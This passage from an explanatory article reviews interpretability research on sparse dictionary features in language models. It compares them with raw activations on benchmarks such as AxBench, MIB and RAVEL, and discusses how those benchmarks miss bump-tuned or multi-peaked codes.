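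One proposed reason for the poor results on known concepts is that a dictionary's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activation. A dictionary could still help a classifier by putting that information in a form that is easier to learn from. But when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, including versions with little data or noisy labels, dictionary features did not beat the original activations.

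For discovery, Peng and colleagues point to a study in which Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that predict how many people engage with a news headline. Starting from dictionary features produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model for ideas. Researchers can then check each hypothesis on the text itself. A feature that misses some examples of its concept is therefore less of a problem for discovery than for detection, where every miss counts as an error.

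Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks supports this position. They made little progress with probes until features from a sparse dictionary suggested which variable to look for, and where. MIB's scores would not have reflected that contribution, because its researchers supply the variable before the search begins.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to rank dictionary features by their effect on whether a model chooses the right verb in sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". The researchers did not specify in advance which steps the search should find. The features it found included some that detect whether a noun is singular or plural and others that mark the end of a clause.

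In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 100 of these components explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Marks and colleagues counted how many parts an explanation needs, whereas MIB measured how accurately the selected parts isolate a given variable, so the two results need not conflict. The comparison also favours the dictionary, because some of the 100 components were error terms, which contain everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Removing these terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

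Peng and colleagues leave open that dictionaries could be useful for known concepts, and they cite the steering results of Arad and colleagues as a sign of progress. They also acknowledge the view that steering and other uses of known concepts matter most. But discovery is harder to score. A benchmark would need a network whose variables the testers know and the searchers don't, and it would have to penalise features that look convincing but come from the dictionary's biases.

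### Where bumps and multiple peaks are missing

None of these benchmarks tests whether a method can find a bump-tuned or multi-peaked code. AxBench treats every concept as present or absent. MIB's variables are categories, such as a country, or have a few separate values, such as the four possible positions of an answer. RAVEL comes closest, since its attributes include latitude, longitude and year of birth, but it checks only whether the model outputs the right token after a swap, not how any unit's activity varies with the number.

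AxBench's scoring would also disadvantage such codes. Its detection score, like average precision for language neurons, can miss a unit that marks the concept by a middle level of activity. Such a unit can score 0.5, the same as guessing. The benchmark's steering test adds a fixed amount along one direction. In the example with nine values, moving unit R to "5" means adding 0.5 when *x* is 1 and subtracting 0.5 when *x* is 9, so no single shift works for both.

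Swapping values, as RAVEL and MIB do, doesn't have this problem. In the network with nine units that each respond to one value, a correlation cutoff of 0.4 kept only the units for 1, 2, 8 and 9. Swapping those four between random pairs of inputs would give the right result in 21 of 81 cases, or 26%, while swapping all nine would always work. An intervention benchmark could therefore expose the missing units if it included a variable with enough values. The number of characters in a line would be a good choice, because researchers know its value at every token and can check whether a swap moves the line break to the right place.
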